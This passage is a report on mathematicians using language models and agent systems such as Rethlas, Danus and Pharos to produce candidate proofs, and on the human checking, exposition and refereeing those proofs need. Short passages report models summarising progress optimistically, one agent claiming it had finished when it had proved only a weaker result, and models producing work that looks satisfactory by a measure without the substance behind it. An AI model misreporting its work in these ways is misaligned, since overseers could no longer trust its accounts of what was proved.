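# How mathematicians use language models to produce proofs, and the human work of checking and understanding them

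## What a proof is for, and the stages between a model's output and accepted mathematics

A mathematical proof is an argument which shows that a statement must be true if certain assumptions are. It may use earlier theorems, whose proofs may use still earlier ones, but in principle it can be traced back to a short list of axioms, the assumptions that mathematicians agree to start from. Other kinds of evidence do not settle a question. Even if a pattern holds for the first trillion whole numbers, the claim that it always holds is still only a conjecture, a statement that people believe but nobody has proved. Until recently, people wrote almost all proofs of research-level theorems. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, and faster than mathematicians can read them.

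A proof should establish that a theorem is true and explain why. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for seven famous problems, wants a proof about the equations of fluid flow because it would bring "not only certitude, but also understanding". De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote that line in *After Math* and distinguish two corresponding notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check without any grasp of the argument. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can understand, share with other experts and use in further work. The two used to come together because nobody could write out an enormously complicated valid argument without first seeing some of the ideas that made the theorem true, but a computer can produce such an argument without that insight.

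A proof can establish a theorem without helping people understand why it is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match, but they relied on a computer to work through more cases than anyone could survey. A good idea can also persuade experts even though the written argument has gaps, and then other people cannot safely build on it. A result therefore needs separate evidence that the theorem is true, that the paper is correct, and that people understand the argument. The theorem can be true even if the paper contains an error, and a correct paper can contain an argument that nobody is able to explain.

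### Informal proofs, formal proofs and the software involved

An informal proof is written for people, in ordinary language and formulas, and leaves out what an expert can fill in. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston described how this works within a specialty. One expert can often explain the proof of a significant new theorem to another in minutes. A lecture on it takes an hour, and the paper runs to 15 or 20 pages, which a colleague needs hours or days to read. Authors rely on facts that everyone in the field accepts, some of which have no written source.

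A formal proof is written in a computer language, with every step explicit, so that a program can check it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, is the most widely used proof language and checker for AI-written mathematics. Its kernel is the small trusted part that accepts or rejects a formal proof. The rest of the software can be unreliable, because no proof counts until the kernel accepts it. Mathlib is the shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean. It covers much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a good deal beyond, but unevenly, because it contains only what people have chosen to add. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) points out that Mathlib had perfectoid spaces, a very advanced recent notion, but in January 2026 still had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use daily.

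A Lean certificate is a formal proof, accepted by Lean's kernel, that someone releases as evidence for a theorem. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain that such a certificate establishes that one exact formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. It does not establish that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind, or that the result is new. Checking that the statement is the intended one matters most with autoformalisation, in which a model translates informal mathematics into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it has the same meaning as the original, but an unfaithful translation can still compile and even have a proof.

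*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, which is roughly a word. It produces text by repeating this prediction. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that runs literature searches, Python or Lean at the model's request, returns the results to the model and keeps it working on the task. The output is a candidate proof, an argument that nobody has checked yet.

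### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medalist, spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 about what should happen next to a candidate proof. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the essay based on the lecture, Tao sets aside the dispute over how good the models are. He assumes that they will soon handle a reasonable fraction of research tasks at reasonable cost, and asks what mathematicians want from problem solving. His method is to write down a goal, look for a way of meeting it that nobody would be happy with, and revise the goal to rule that out.

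The obvious first goal is to solve as many unsolved problems as possible, but the solutions must also pass verification. Anyone who pursues only the first goal will produce many wrong solutions. This problem is older than AI, and mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady supply of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

A model may now produce a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including the person who prompted it. Tao gives the example of the online database of Paul Erdős's problems, which holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has come forward to vouch for them, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to. This is evidence of a shortage of checkers as much as a lack of understanding. A clearer case came three months after Tao's essay, when a proof of the Riemann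 hypothesis was released as Lean code with no readable paper.

A third requirement is therefore exposition, the long-standing duty to explain a result so that other mathematicians can follow it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that mathematicians must at least explain what they did, including which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. According to Tao, models do this badly. Their grammar and formatting are nearly flawless, but they often dwell on trivialities, rush through the novel part of the argument and fail to relate the result to earlier literature. Tao expects them to improve, but he sees a danger in that too. Human papers tend to show where the argument is hard, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these signs where to slow down. Polishing can remove the signs along with the typos, which makes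 the text "easy to read and hard to learn from".

A correct and readable proof may still go unused. Tao's fourth version of the goal adds that other mathematicians must accept the proof, value it and work it into what they do. Acceptance currently depends on journals, whose editors and referees are mostly unpaid. Authors can help by describing their false starts and the route they took to the proof, both of which current models largely hide. Software can filter out submissions with missing references or incoherent writing, but Tao does not believe that journals can do without human referees.

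The last addition is canonicalisation, the absorption of a result into textbooks in its natural form. Mathematicians restate the theorem at the right level of generality, replace the first proof with a more natural one, and connect the theorem to related results. Tao calls this the slowest and most valuable stage. One reason he gave in the lecture, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), is that engineers and physicists want textbooks rather than the latest journal papers. Language models also learned from textbooks.

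The single step from problem to solution has become a chain:

generation → verification → exposition → acceptance through publication → canonicalisation

Mathematicians could leave most of this unwritten for so long because progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique on the way, students learned it, and a textbook followed. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress on the other goals too. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. AI companies have commercial reasons to pursue the achievements that are easiest to announce, and models are unusually good at producing work that looks satisfactory by a given measure but lacks the quality it is supposed to indicate.

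The chain describes only problem solving. Tao says that theory building is at least as important and needs its own analysis. The chain also takes the open problem as given, while Liu describes research as a six-stage loop that begins earlier, when someone notices a phenomenon and proposes a conjecture, and ends with applications. Liu puts understanding before communication, which was natural when the author of a proof was its first reader. Tao's order is closer to what happens now, because it allows a write-up to exist before anyone has understood the argument.

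### From proof scarcity to proof abundance

Journals, prizes, priority rules and hiring committees all grew up when proofs were hard to come by. Tao calls that the era of proof scarcity and expects an era of proof abundance to replace it. In another talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao likens the change to what happened in genetics, where gene sequencing turned a shortage of data into a flood. If generation speeds up and nothing else changes, the essay predicts a backlog at each later stage:

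- candidate proofs pile up faster than anyone can verify them;
- verified proofs pile up faster than anyone can write them up readably;
- even correct and well-written papers overwhelm volunteer referees;
- published proofs become too numerous for the community to work into definitive form.

Some of this strain predates language models. The literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer and more specialised, and editors were short of referees.

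A little arithmetic shows why cheaper proofs alone do not help. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) considers claims that come with a machine-checked certificate. Let B be the yearly budget for producing them and g the cost of each. Let H be the expert hours available in a year, and a the hours an expert needs to audit one claim, that is, to establish what it amounts to. Then at most B/g claims appear in a year, experts can audit at most H/a of them, and, with production at its limit, the backlog grows whenever

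B/g > H/a.

As models improve, g falls and the left side rises. The right side stays the same because, according to the paper, nothing drives a towards zero. A reader who followed a proof line by line would also notice whether the theorem made sense. When the kernel checks the lines instead, a person still has to check whether the theorem makes sense, now as a separate task. The assumption that a stays put is the part of the argument most open to doubt. If models learn to explain their proofs well, an audit should take less time, but a would have to fall about as fast as g to stop the queue growing.

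Reports from practice fit the prediction so far. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis called Banach space theory, verification was one of the main bottlenecks and generation was not. The paper suggests Lean as a remedy. Lean may well make verification easier, but *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) argues that a formal library maintained by agents takes care of checking while making the later stage of digestion harder, because the library grows faster than anyone can read it. Digestion is the work of understanding a proof, explaining it and using its ideas.

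### Thurston's claim that the product is understanding

Thurston had already caused a small glut of proofs by himself. Early in his career he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and proved striking theorems faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which gave top-level reasoning and assumed background that few readers had, and his own belief that colleagues wanted answers. He decided that they wanted more to understand the subject themselves, and that they also needed some theorems left to get credit for. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to convey how he thought in notes sent to a mailing list that reached about 1,200 people. This is one man's recollection,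 but in it the field emptied even though the proofs were human and the theorems were good.

Thurston argued in the essay that what mathematicians "are producing is human understanding" and that theorems are a means to it. He compared treating theorems as the goal to the mistake of a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the printout was not what he wanted. He thought people objected to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem for the same reason. Few seriously doubted the result, but people wanted to know why it was true and could not learn that from the computation.

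People often quote Thurston's essay now but forget what prompted it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that he was defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as a grand insight whose proof he never fully published. Their complaint in 1993 was about too little written proof, whereas the worry in 2026 is about verified proof that comes without the insight. Thurston said he was not asking for lower standards. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that a mathematician of such extraordinary power might get by on informal channels, but that he should be careful about assuming others could. Their point about reliability is fair, but it does not address Thurston's claim about what the theorems are for.

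Thurston was half right about formal proofs. He expected interactive programs to become part of a mathematician's ordinary equipment. He also judged that formal proofs were, for the present, "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", though they are now within reach.

### From the 2025 olympiad to November 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* places the tipping point in July 2025 and covers the months up to early 2026. Liu gives dates for most of the later results.

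- July 2025: models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.
- October 2025: Ernest Ryu of UCLA starts the sessions with ChatGPT that settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method.
- January 2026: GPT-5.2 Pro proves several minor Erdős problems.
- February 2026: models solve more than half of the ten research questions in the first First Proof test.
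- May 2026: an internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's conjecture on unit distances between points in the plane.
- June 2026: the Leiden Declaration sets out recommendations on AI for mathematicians, with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union.
- July 2026: Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a counterexample, which Claude Fable 5 helped to find, to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.
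- 1 August 2026: OpenAI releases results on ten open problems, with Lean certificates for all ten.
- 23 August 2026: Alpöge posts a Claude-written construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question from 1947.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI announces a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.
- October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified.
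- 20 November 2026: Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge post a proof of Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean.
- 20 November 2026: Tao, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists that day's results by how "digested" they are and puts the Riemann proof last.
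- 21 November 2026: the Lean and Mathlib communities certify that Alpöge's code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, records.

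## How candidate proofs are produced

The simplest way to get a candidate proof is to type a problem into a chat window. Mathematicians who do this regularly say the model mostly does small jobs for them and only occasionally writes a proof worth keeping. Agents that work on one problem for hours or days have found proofs that the same or stronger models failed to write in a chat. In both cases, people choose the problem and decide whether the result answers it. Beyond that, their contribution ranges from nothing to the key idea of the proof.

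### Conversations with a model

Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, has written two accounts, a year apart, of what language models do for his research. In the first, *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025) found them helpful for writing code, searching the literature and formatting documents, but not for proofs. He could run code or look at a diagram and see at once whether it was what he wanted, but checking a proof took work. Readers of a human proof can usually concentrate on the few places where an error is likely, whereas any line of a model's proof could be wrong. In one of his examples, a model treated odd and even values of a whole number n separately, and in the even case it wrote that n/2 was odd, which is false whenever 4 divides n.

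A year later, Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, still found models of little use for solving his problems and thought them poor at explaining papers, but they had become good at what he calls sanity checks. He uses these when he reaches a statement in his own work that he does not fully understand, which may be false or may have a standard proof he has forgotten. He writes a self-contained description and asks the model for a counterexample or a simple argument. A serious reply can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask when he is about to take a break, and often writing the description is enough to clear up his confusion. If the reply contains a useful observation, he can usually recognize it quickly. If it is a long argument from deep theorems, he has to check the model's work instead of having it check his, and he may not bother.

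Pixton did bother once, for a statement he cared about. He suggested an approach, and the model returned a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation that he had missed. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them, then gave up and replaced all three steps with a better argument of his own. He writes that, in hindsight, he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

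Pixton estimates that models speed up his research by no more than about 15%. Coding and literature searches never took much of his time, and the main limit is still how well he understands the mathematics. He notes that this is one person's guess about one kind of work. Many of his problems involve finding a good formula or a nice description of some object, and models seem to do better at proving or disproving a definite statement. He also thinks the famous successes hide a low success rate on problems that experts have reason to believe are hard.

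In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) of Université Paris Cité describes using models to suggest approaches, find counterexamples and prove results, including main theorems. Using them has also led him to start on years of notes that he had put aside for later. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find errors in it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he gives their agreement much less weight because different models tend to make the same mistakes. He worries about errors within pages of otherwise sensible mathematics, such as an unnoticed extra assumption or a theorem applied in a setting where it does not hold.

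A suggestion about the general approach can be enough for a model to find a proof. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a problem in theoretical computer science that its author first posed in 2015. The author tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and made only partial progress. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague who works in a different part of the field, gave the same model the problem but told it to first try proving the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution. He chose this approach because he guessed that models were better at proofs of that kind. After nearly an hour, the model returned a proof of more than seven pages. O'Donnell may have been lucky, since a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. The author could not get an intuition for the argument and wrote a separate two-page proof, which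 was easier to find once it was clear that the problem was NP-hard.

### Rethlas, an author and a referee

Idrissi's routine of getting an argument from one model and having others attack it is easy to automate. Rethlas, an open-source agent that a group based mainly at Peking University described in April 2026, does this with a generate-verify loop, in which one model writes a proof, a second with no memory of the writing criticises it, and the first revises. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, and Liu set out the procedure:

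1. A person writes the problem in a file and can add papers for the agent to read.
2. The writer looks at where things stand and picks one of several "skills", which are short instruction files modelled on mathematicians' habits. One tells it to work out toy examples, another to look for counterexamples, and others to search for known results, split the goal into subgoals or try a direct proof. There is no fixed order.
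3. If every plan fails, the writer starts several copies of itself in parallel. Each copy takes one plan, together with a list of the difficulties that all the plans ran into. If these fail too, the writer looks for an obstacle that they have in common and makes new plans around it.
4. The writer produces a "blueprint", a paper-like file of lemmas with proofs that ends with the main theorem in its original wording.
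5. The referee reads the blueprint and returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair.
6. The loop repeats until the referee finds no critical errors and no gaps.

The writer model keeps its context, the text it can read, from one round to the next, so it can consult earlier dead ends and partial results. The referee model starts afresh every time and is given only the blueprint and the references. Liu compares this to ordinary refereeing, because authors believe their own proofs and a model is also bad at finding fault with an argument it has just produced. Both models can use Matlas, a search engine that now covers 8.51 million mathematical statements. The software blocks searching in every other round so that the writer alternates between reading and working things out alone.

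A blueprint that passes is still a candidate proof, because no person has checked it.

Brian Conrad suggested one of the test problems. A cocharacter is a map from the nonzero numbers, under multiplication, into a group G that polynomial equations define. Two cocharacters are conjugate if some element of G turns one into the other. Suppose that they become conjugate when G may also use numbers from a larger field K. Were they already conjugate over the original field k? In symbols, the question is whether the map

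X\_\*(G)/G(k) → X\_\*(G\_K)/G(K)

is injective, where X\_\*(G) is the set of cocharacters. Mathematicians knew that the answer was yes for certain well-behaved groups and fields, but the general case was not in the literature. GPT-5.5 Pro, in its web interface, solved the easy cases and gave a wrong proof of the general one. Rethlas, which ran on the ordinary GPT-5.5, found a correct proof in 44 minutes.

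The proof's one flaw was a bad citation, which resulted from the agent's own rules. The argument needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas must quote the full statement of any outside result it uses. To avoid reproducing the book, the agent cited a survey on Conrad's homepage, but the survey's version of the theorem leaves out the part the proof needs. The theorem was true and the argument worked, but a reader who followed the reference would not have found that part.

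People supplied only the question in that case. They did more in a problem from p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, where mathematicians proposed conjectures for Rethlas to work on. Rethlas proved the conjectures, showed that one assumption was unnecessary and replaced a vague condition with an explicit one. When the mathematicians removed another condition, Rethlas found a counterexample. Ju and colleagues think this way of working is closer to real research than proving a finished statement, and they are probably right, since the mathematicians learned which of their assumptions mattered.

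A single loop has trouble with long proofs. Rethlas follows one main approach at a time. The writer rereads the whole blueprint in every round, including proofs of lemmas it only needs to quote, and two writers cannot safely edit the same file at once.

### Danus and the graph of verified facts

Danus, which the same group released in July 2026, replaces the single blueprint with a shared collection of small results. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Danus*, describe the system and six problems that they used it on. (The first author is Jihao Liu. Shurui Liu, who wrote the *Notes*, is also on the team.)

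A main agent plans the search and hands out tasks, but does no mathematics itself. Between three and nine workers, each a copy of the Rethlas writer, take on one small claim at a time, which may be a lemma, an example or a possible counterexample. A worker sends its claim and proof to a verifier, which judges every submission with a fresh context. The worker revises the proof if the verifier rejects it. Once the verifier accepts the proof, the system files the claim as a "fact", with its proof and a list of the earlier facts that the proof uses.

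The facts form a fact graph, with an arrow from one fact to another if the proof of the second relies on the first. If fact 12 uses facts 3 and 7, and somebody finds an error in fact 3, the system removes fact 3, fact 12 and anything built on fact 12, but keeps fact 7. A worker can use fact 7 without reading its proof, so the worker's context stays short even when the whole argument runs to many pages. Failed attempts and unproved ideas go into a separate memory that everyone can consult, but no proof may rely on them.

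The software enforces these roles by controlling which tools each agent can call. The main agent has no tool for submitting facts, so its guesses cannot get into the graph. Every hour or two it summarises the state of the search and asks a stronger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, for strategic advice, which goes into the memory, not the graph. A separate agent writes progress reports for the mathematicians. It may not estimate progress as a number, and it may call a result proven only if a fact settles it unconditionally. Liu and colleagues added these rules because models otherwise summarise optimistically, describing an argument that still depends on an unproved assumption as "essentially complete".

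The whole design depends on the verifier. If each accepted fact had an independent chance ε of being wrong, a proof that rests on N facts would be free of errors with probability

(1 − ε)^N.

If each of 499 facts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is less than 1%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is still only about 61%. Liu and colleagues report that their verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof, and that most of the exceptions came from mistakes in papers the proofs cited. Other groups have since built stricter checkers as separate tools.

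### The matroid run

The figure of 499 comes from the largest of the six searches. A matroid is an abstract record of which items in a collection depend on one another, as three arrows drawn on a flat sheet do. Some matroids come from a geometric arrangement, and these have a smooth space with a tangent bundle, which records the directions in which one can move at each point. The problem was to construct a matching algebraic object for every matroid, including those that don't come from a geometric arrangement, and to show that it had three properties.

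The team found this problem by luck. In May 2026 Ronnie Cheng told Shurui Liu over lunch that he had just finished a paper on it and that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the main results. Cheng agreed to hold the paper back so that the agents could not find it. The mathematicians therefore knew from the start that the statement was true and had a proof of reasonable length. Knowing this makes it much easier to justify letting a search run for days, but nobody can know it about a problem that no one has solved.

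Three systems received the same prompt, which suggested no approach. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas ran three times and never produced a proof that its own referee accepted, because it kept confusing closely related notions. Danus solved the problem with seven workers between 14 and 18 June. Cheng, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications*, report about 50 hours of active running time, 13 consultations with GPT-5.5 Pro, 636 proof attempts and 151 counterexamples. The graph ended with 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 deep. Shurui Liu says that the main theorem needs 499 of them, while the Danus paper gives 664. On either count, about four-fifths of the facts the workers proved were not used in the proof.

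Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between Rethlas and Danus to how the agents were organised, since both systems used the same models as workers and verifier. That is plausible, but Danus also had seven workers to Rethlas's one, and advice from a stronger model. The experiment does not show how Rethlas would have done with as much computing time.

Danus then reported that it had finished, but the problem asked for an object built with whole-number coefficients, and Danus had constructed one that allowed fractions. After the mathematicians pointed this out, Danus produced the whole-number version. The mathematicians also checked the manuscript and found one lemma without a valid justification, though the lemma was true and had a short proof.

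### What people added to the Danus runs

For all six problems, people supplied the statement, gave routine instructions, checked the finished manuscript and tidied its notation. The table shows what else they contributed.

| Problem | Size of the search | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible bound for certain curves on foliated spaces | 63 facts, 239 failed paths | Two papers to start from, and later a way to simplify one section |
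| An index conjecture for three-dimensional foliations | 784 facts, 77 needed | A method for two of the five cases, and a request for a stronger theorem, with hints |
| A bound on "Cartier indices" in families of spaces | Seven workers | The correction of a misread assumption |
| Growth rate of the Matryoshka numbers | 100 facts, 37 needed, about 90 minutes | Nothing |
| Two geometric tests for a hidden symmetry of singular points | 687 facts, about ten needed | The discovery that a cited paper contained a wrong definition |
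| Tangent classes of matroids | 3,157 facts, 499 or 664 needed, about five days | The observation that the proof settled only a weaker version |

The Matryoshka numbers are a sequence that comes up in the mathematics of cosmological models. A conjecture gave a precise formula for how fast they grow, and Danus went almost straight to the proof. In other cases, human help was small but necessary. In the Cartier index problem, Danus settled everything except one case. An expert found that Danus had misread "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3" in a PDF of a paper, and after this correction it completed the proof. Shurui Liu now advises people to give agents LaTeX or plain-text files where possible, to avoid loose notation, and to write "prove or disprove" if the statement might be false.

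In two of the six problems, people corrected an error that Danus had picked up from its reading, and in the matroid problem they noticed that it had proved less than the problem required. The index conjecture was the only problem in which people provided a missing mathematical idea during the search. Danus had split that problem into five cases without help and solved three of them by a method that the experts did not expect. It could not solve the other two, which the experts considered the easy ones. An expert suggested the foliated minimal model program, a standard method for simplifying the spaces involved, and Danus used it to finish both cases.

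After the search, the main agent turns the graph into a paper. This step introduces new errors because the agent compresses several facts into a sentence or adds a linking argument that no verifier has checked. In the Cartier index problem, a key lemma in the first draft was wrong, although the underlying facts were correct. Danus therefore sends the finished manuscript back to the verifier and revises it until it passes. People still check it afterwards. Results that took Danus a day or two typically took experts a week or two to check.

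### Pharos and the board of strategies

Danus cut problems into small steps because its workers could not manage large ones. The small steps became a handicap when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra, and the group rebuilt the system as Pharos in September 2026. Pharos workers take on harder facts and spend one to two hours on each, compared with about ten minutes in Danus. They can also run numerical experiments within a set budget. Pharos does not use the outside consultant that Danus had.

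The main addition is a route board, a file in which the main agent records every strategy, its current state and what to try next. The agent tries techniques from the literature before inventing new routes. Each worker is briefed only on its own route, which keeps it from mixing up two lines of argument. Workers still share facts across routes, so a result from one route can be used in another.

The best-documented run concerns a theorem that had already been proved. In 1986 Yoichi Miyaoka and Shigefumi Mori proved a criterion for when a space defined by polynomial equations contains rational curves, which can be traced out by simple formulas in a single parameter. The criterion leads to a proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which Mori had settled in 1979. To prove a statement about ordinary numbers, Miyaoka and Mori's proof passes to arithmetic modulo a prime, where an operation called Frobenius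 can increase a certain degree as much as needed, and then carries the curves back. Bin Guo and Song-Yan Xie wanted a proof that avoids this detour.

Pharos found one. Guo and Xie (2026), in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle*, explain that it replaces Frobenius with jets, which are the first k terms of a power series that describes a small piece of curve. The amplification now comes from the sum

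h\_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

which grows without limit as k increases. If k is large enough, all the higher terms of a suitable jet must vanish, and what is left is a polynomial of low degree. Put this polynomial into the equations that define the space, and the result has degree less than k. The jet was chosen so that the result also vanishes up to order k. A polynomial can only do both if it is zero, so the equations hold exactly and the short piece extends to a whole curve inside the space. A further step turns this into rational curves through the required points.

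Earlier, Guo, Xie and a colleague had spent many rounds guiding GPT-6 Astra Pro in its web interface without getting a solution. Pharos, using GPT-6 Astra, found a proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes with no human intervention. It explored seven main routes, refined them into 30 smaller ones, and combined two of the seven in the final proof. The proof uses four of the 273 facts in Pharos's graph. A single Pharos fact can represent an hour or more of work, so these counts don't show that Pharos was far more wasteful than Danus.

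### How much the hints helped

Shurui Liu reports that with expert hints at the start, Pharos found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 40% less time. Guo and Xie say it took about ten hours. They write that the hints were records of their earlier conversations with AI systems, which had led them down several unsuccessful paths. They asked the Pharos team to submit ZIP archives of these records with the problem, as a guide to what not to try.

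About 19 hours into the first run, Guo and Xie received a progress report proposing approaches that the archives should have ruled out, and they suggested stopping the run to save money. The Pharos team had a rule to continue while the system still had a promising direction, so the team let it run, and the proof arrived an hour later. No one had realised until then that the archives were missing from the submission, which was why Pharos had been repeating failed approaches.

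The shorter time came from the second run, which had the archives. This suggests that a record of failures is useful, and an expert can provide one with little effort. But the comparison is between only two runs, and two identical runs might also have differed by several hours. The first run also gives a reason for caution about expert judgement, since following the experts' advice to stop would have lost the proof.

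Hints about what to look for may be more useful than hints about what to avoid. The mathematicians A. Shelley and H. Bosch used an agent, Pharos, to work on bounds for two problems that looked related, one about networks of shortest paths and one about a kind of billiards. Its first attempt did not improve any bounds. They then gave it one of Bosch's papers and a new bound to work from, and in about an hour it improved Bosch's result from superexponential to exponential growth. Bosch then suggested that both problems might fit into a common framework. Within another hour, Pharos had found a single definition that covered both and had written a manuscript based on it. Claude Fable 5.1 on its own had failed to find a common framework. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying the proof before they posted it.

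Liu and colleagues reach a similar view from the Danus runs. More workers and more time help when the task is to find an existing path to the proof. When the problem needs an idea that no single call to the model proposes, the extra workers repeat themselves and accumulate shallow results.

### OpenAI's ten results and what they cost

AI companies can work on a different scale, with models that nobody else has. The ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 included new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack and the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts from them with the model's help, and the model then turned each argument into a Lean certificate.

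OpenAI staff chose the problems, selected the results to publish and worked on the papers, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI says that the mathematical arguments came from the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received. OpenAI published the model's account of how it found each proof, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not publish the prompts.

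The most quoted number in the announcement is $2,000, the cost of finding solutions to all ten problems, or about $200 each on average. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, read it as up to $2,000 for each result, but OpenAI's sentence refers to the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". The cost is notional, because OpenAI calculated it from what it charges customers for Sol, a different model. As worded, it covers only the search for solutions, not the manuscripts, the Lean proofs or the time of the people involved.

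It also leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but it has not disclosed how many or what they cost. This matters a great deal. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then each solution costs

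c / p

once the failures are included. An attempt that costs $200 gives a solution for $400 if half the attempts succeed, and for $10,000 if one in fifty does.

One test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, counts every failure. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave each model up to $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, or 3%. Spending the full budget on every problem would have cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solution. The comparison with OpenAI's $200 is rough because the problems were different, the budget cut off long attempts, and the $300 also had to cover the Lean proof. Still, a mathematician should expect the cost of trying a model on a hard problem of their own to be nearer $10,200 than $200.

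OpenAI was more open about its next large effort, which produced the Navier–Stokes proof of September. It set agents to work on all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and a few others, using an internal model. According to company figures quoted by Willison, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens of output in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes, and found the proof after 88 hours. The Lean version took another 17 hours. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

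OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes, which most mathematicians will never do, but the Pharos run that produced the jet proof used less than two weeks' allowance of a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

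## What expert referees find in AI-written proofs

Adamczewski and Bloom call company announcements that leave out failed attempts "a numerator without a denominator". First Proof, a project that a group of research mathematicians began in 2026, reports failed attempts as well as successes. For each round, the organisers collect ten problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and test how many of the problems AI systems can solve. They held rounds in February, June and October. In June and October they also ran the systems themselves, had experts referee every answer, and published all the answers and referee reports.

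Models cannot look up the solution to an unpublished problem, and referees can compare the models' answers with a human proof. But these problems are easier than open ones because somebody has already stated them precisely and shown that they can be settled in a few pages.

### February 2026: ten lemmas and no grades

For the first test, in *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas from larger projects, with proofs of roughly five pages or less. They had tried about 20 questions on the models then available to find the limits of what the models could do. They posted encrypted solutions and released the key about a week later. Anyone could take part, and the organisers set no grading scheme and did not check how much human help a system received.

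*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI concluded that at least five of the answers were probably correct. It had initially believed a sixth was too, but that one turned out to be wrong. Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that runs a generate-verify loop on a Gemini model. Most of the experts its developers consulted judged six of its answers correct, and it gave no answer to the other four problems.

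Estimates of how many problems the models solved collectively range from six to eight. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some answers nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. They designed the next test to avoid both difficulties.

### June 2026: 39 answers and 30 referees

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians in a wide range of fields for problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system that kept the data, and not to work for AI companies during the project. They wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard it had been to find. An expert refereed each human solution.

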